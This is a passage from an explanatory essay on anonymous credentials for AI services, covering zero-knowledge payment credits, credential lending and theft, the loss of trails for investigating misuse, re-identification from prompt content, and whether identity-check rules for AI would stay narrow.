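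Other proposals deal with payment. Mao, Liao and colleagues (2024) suggested using a type of blind signature to stop AI companies from linking requests to the people who make them. Crapis and Ethereum co-founder Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, propose that users deposit money in an automatic contract on a blockchain and draw on it anonymously. In their example, a user deposits $100 and makes 500 requests, and the provider knows only that somebody has paid for each one.

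For each request, the user's software proves that

(number of requests so far, including this one) × maximum price ≤ deposit + refunds

Suppose a user deposits $10 and each request can cost at most 10 cents. At that maximum, the deposit covers 100 requests. If each request actually costs 4 cents and the provider refunds the other 6, the deposit covers nearly 250.

A user who spends the same credit twice reveals their secret, and anyone who has the secret can take the user's deposit. Each request carries one point on a straight line, and the secret is the value where that line crosses the vertical axis. A single point could lie on any number of lines, so it reveals nothing about the secret. If the user spends the same credit twice, the provider has two points on the same line and can draw it. For example, the points (2, 13) and (5, 22) give a slope of 3 and a secret of 7.

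### Lending, theft and the missing trail

Anonymity makes it safer to lend a credential. A person who rents out a normal account may have to explain what the renter did with it, but nothing connects an anonymous credential to its owner. The main protection against resale is the rate limit. If each credential allows 100 requests a day, a reseller needs 1,000 lenders to supply 100,000 requests a day.

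World ID can also check at the time of use that the person's face matches the credential. *BioBind* (2026) describes one version that runs on the user's phone and a draft version in which a sealed program on a cloud server sees the raw images. A paid recruit could still look into the camera, but the reseller might have to pay for every check. Honest users would also have to show their faces again.

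A thief who copies the secret from someone's phone can use up that person's allowance. The owner can report the theft and ask the issuer to revoke the credential. But the owner may take longer to notice, because the provider cannot warn them about an unusual login without knowing whose credential was used.

Investigators would lose the most from anonymous authentication. The IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), an early draft for an internet standard, concedes that it does not support lists of banned users or audits of what a program has done. An issuer can revoke a credential when its owner reports it stolen, but an AI provider that receives a request for malware has no name to pass on and can't find the same person's other requests. Providers would therefore have much less data for monitoring across accounts, one of the better ways to find organised misuse.

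Crapis and Buterin propose a second deposit that the provider could destroy, but not keep, when a user breaks its rules. The provider would have no financial reason to make false accusations. However, their outline identifies the offender only by a one-time tag that is meant to be untraceable to any deposit, and they do not explain how the contract would find the right deposit to destroy. Losing a deposit would also do little to deter someone planning mass harm.

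#### What the prompts reveal

The content of a user's requests can sometimes identify them even when their name is hidden. Pham and colleagues took real conversations with AI models and tried to match the most recent quarter of them to earlier ones from known users by comparing numerical summaries of their content. They correctly matched at least one conversation for 50 to 75 percent of programmers using coding agents and up to 10 percent of ordinary chat users. Using software to rewrite the prompts and disguise their authors made almost no difference.

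This harms privacy without helping the police much. There were only about 30 programmers. At the same settings, the method also wrongly matched up to 10 percent of people who had no earlier conversations on record, so a search through 1,000 such people could produce 100 false leads.

A designer could restore the trail by adding a key that lets a court identify the person behind a credential. Users would then have to trust whoever held the key, and hackers would have a reason to steal it.

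### Would an identity duty stay narrow?

Supporters of risk-tiered checks argue that the burden should depend on what the user wants to do. In *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, the business research company Forrester compares some uses of AI to high-risk transactions in banking and healthcare, where strong identity checks are normal. A request to summarise a sports team's strategy needs no such check. On this view, an anonymous credential could be enough for everyday use, while someone who wanted help building working cyberattacks would have to give a name. This seems proportionate, since few people need the most dangerous abilities, and many of those who do already work for organisations that can vouch for them.

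Opponents doubt that the duty would stay narrow. EFF, an American digital rights group, calls age verification systems surveillance systems and considers leaks from them inevitable. By April 2026, 25 US states had some kind of age verification law, covering social media as well as pornography, according to Bloomberg Government's *Vague Age Verification Laws Fuel Surge in ID Tech Vendors* (2026). Many of the companies selling the checks began by doing KYC for banks. Once those systems exist, extending them to another kind of website costs little.

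South Korea offers evidence for both sides. It introduced identity checks for election websites, then extended them to 35 large sites in 2007 and 153 by 2009. But the courts later reversed much of this. In 2021 the Constitutional Court ended the checks on news sites during elections (Election Judgments, *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns*, 2021). It then upheld checks on public institutions' message boards by five votes to four (Choi, *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*).

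Identification checks for AI could also spread because ordinary models keep gaining abilities that only the best ones used to have. A law that required identification for any model above a fixed level of ability might cover most chatbots within a few years without anyone voting to extend it. It would cover fewer models if the threshold rose with the abilities of freely available open-weight models.
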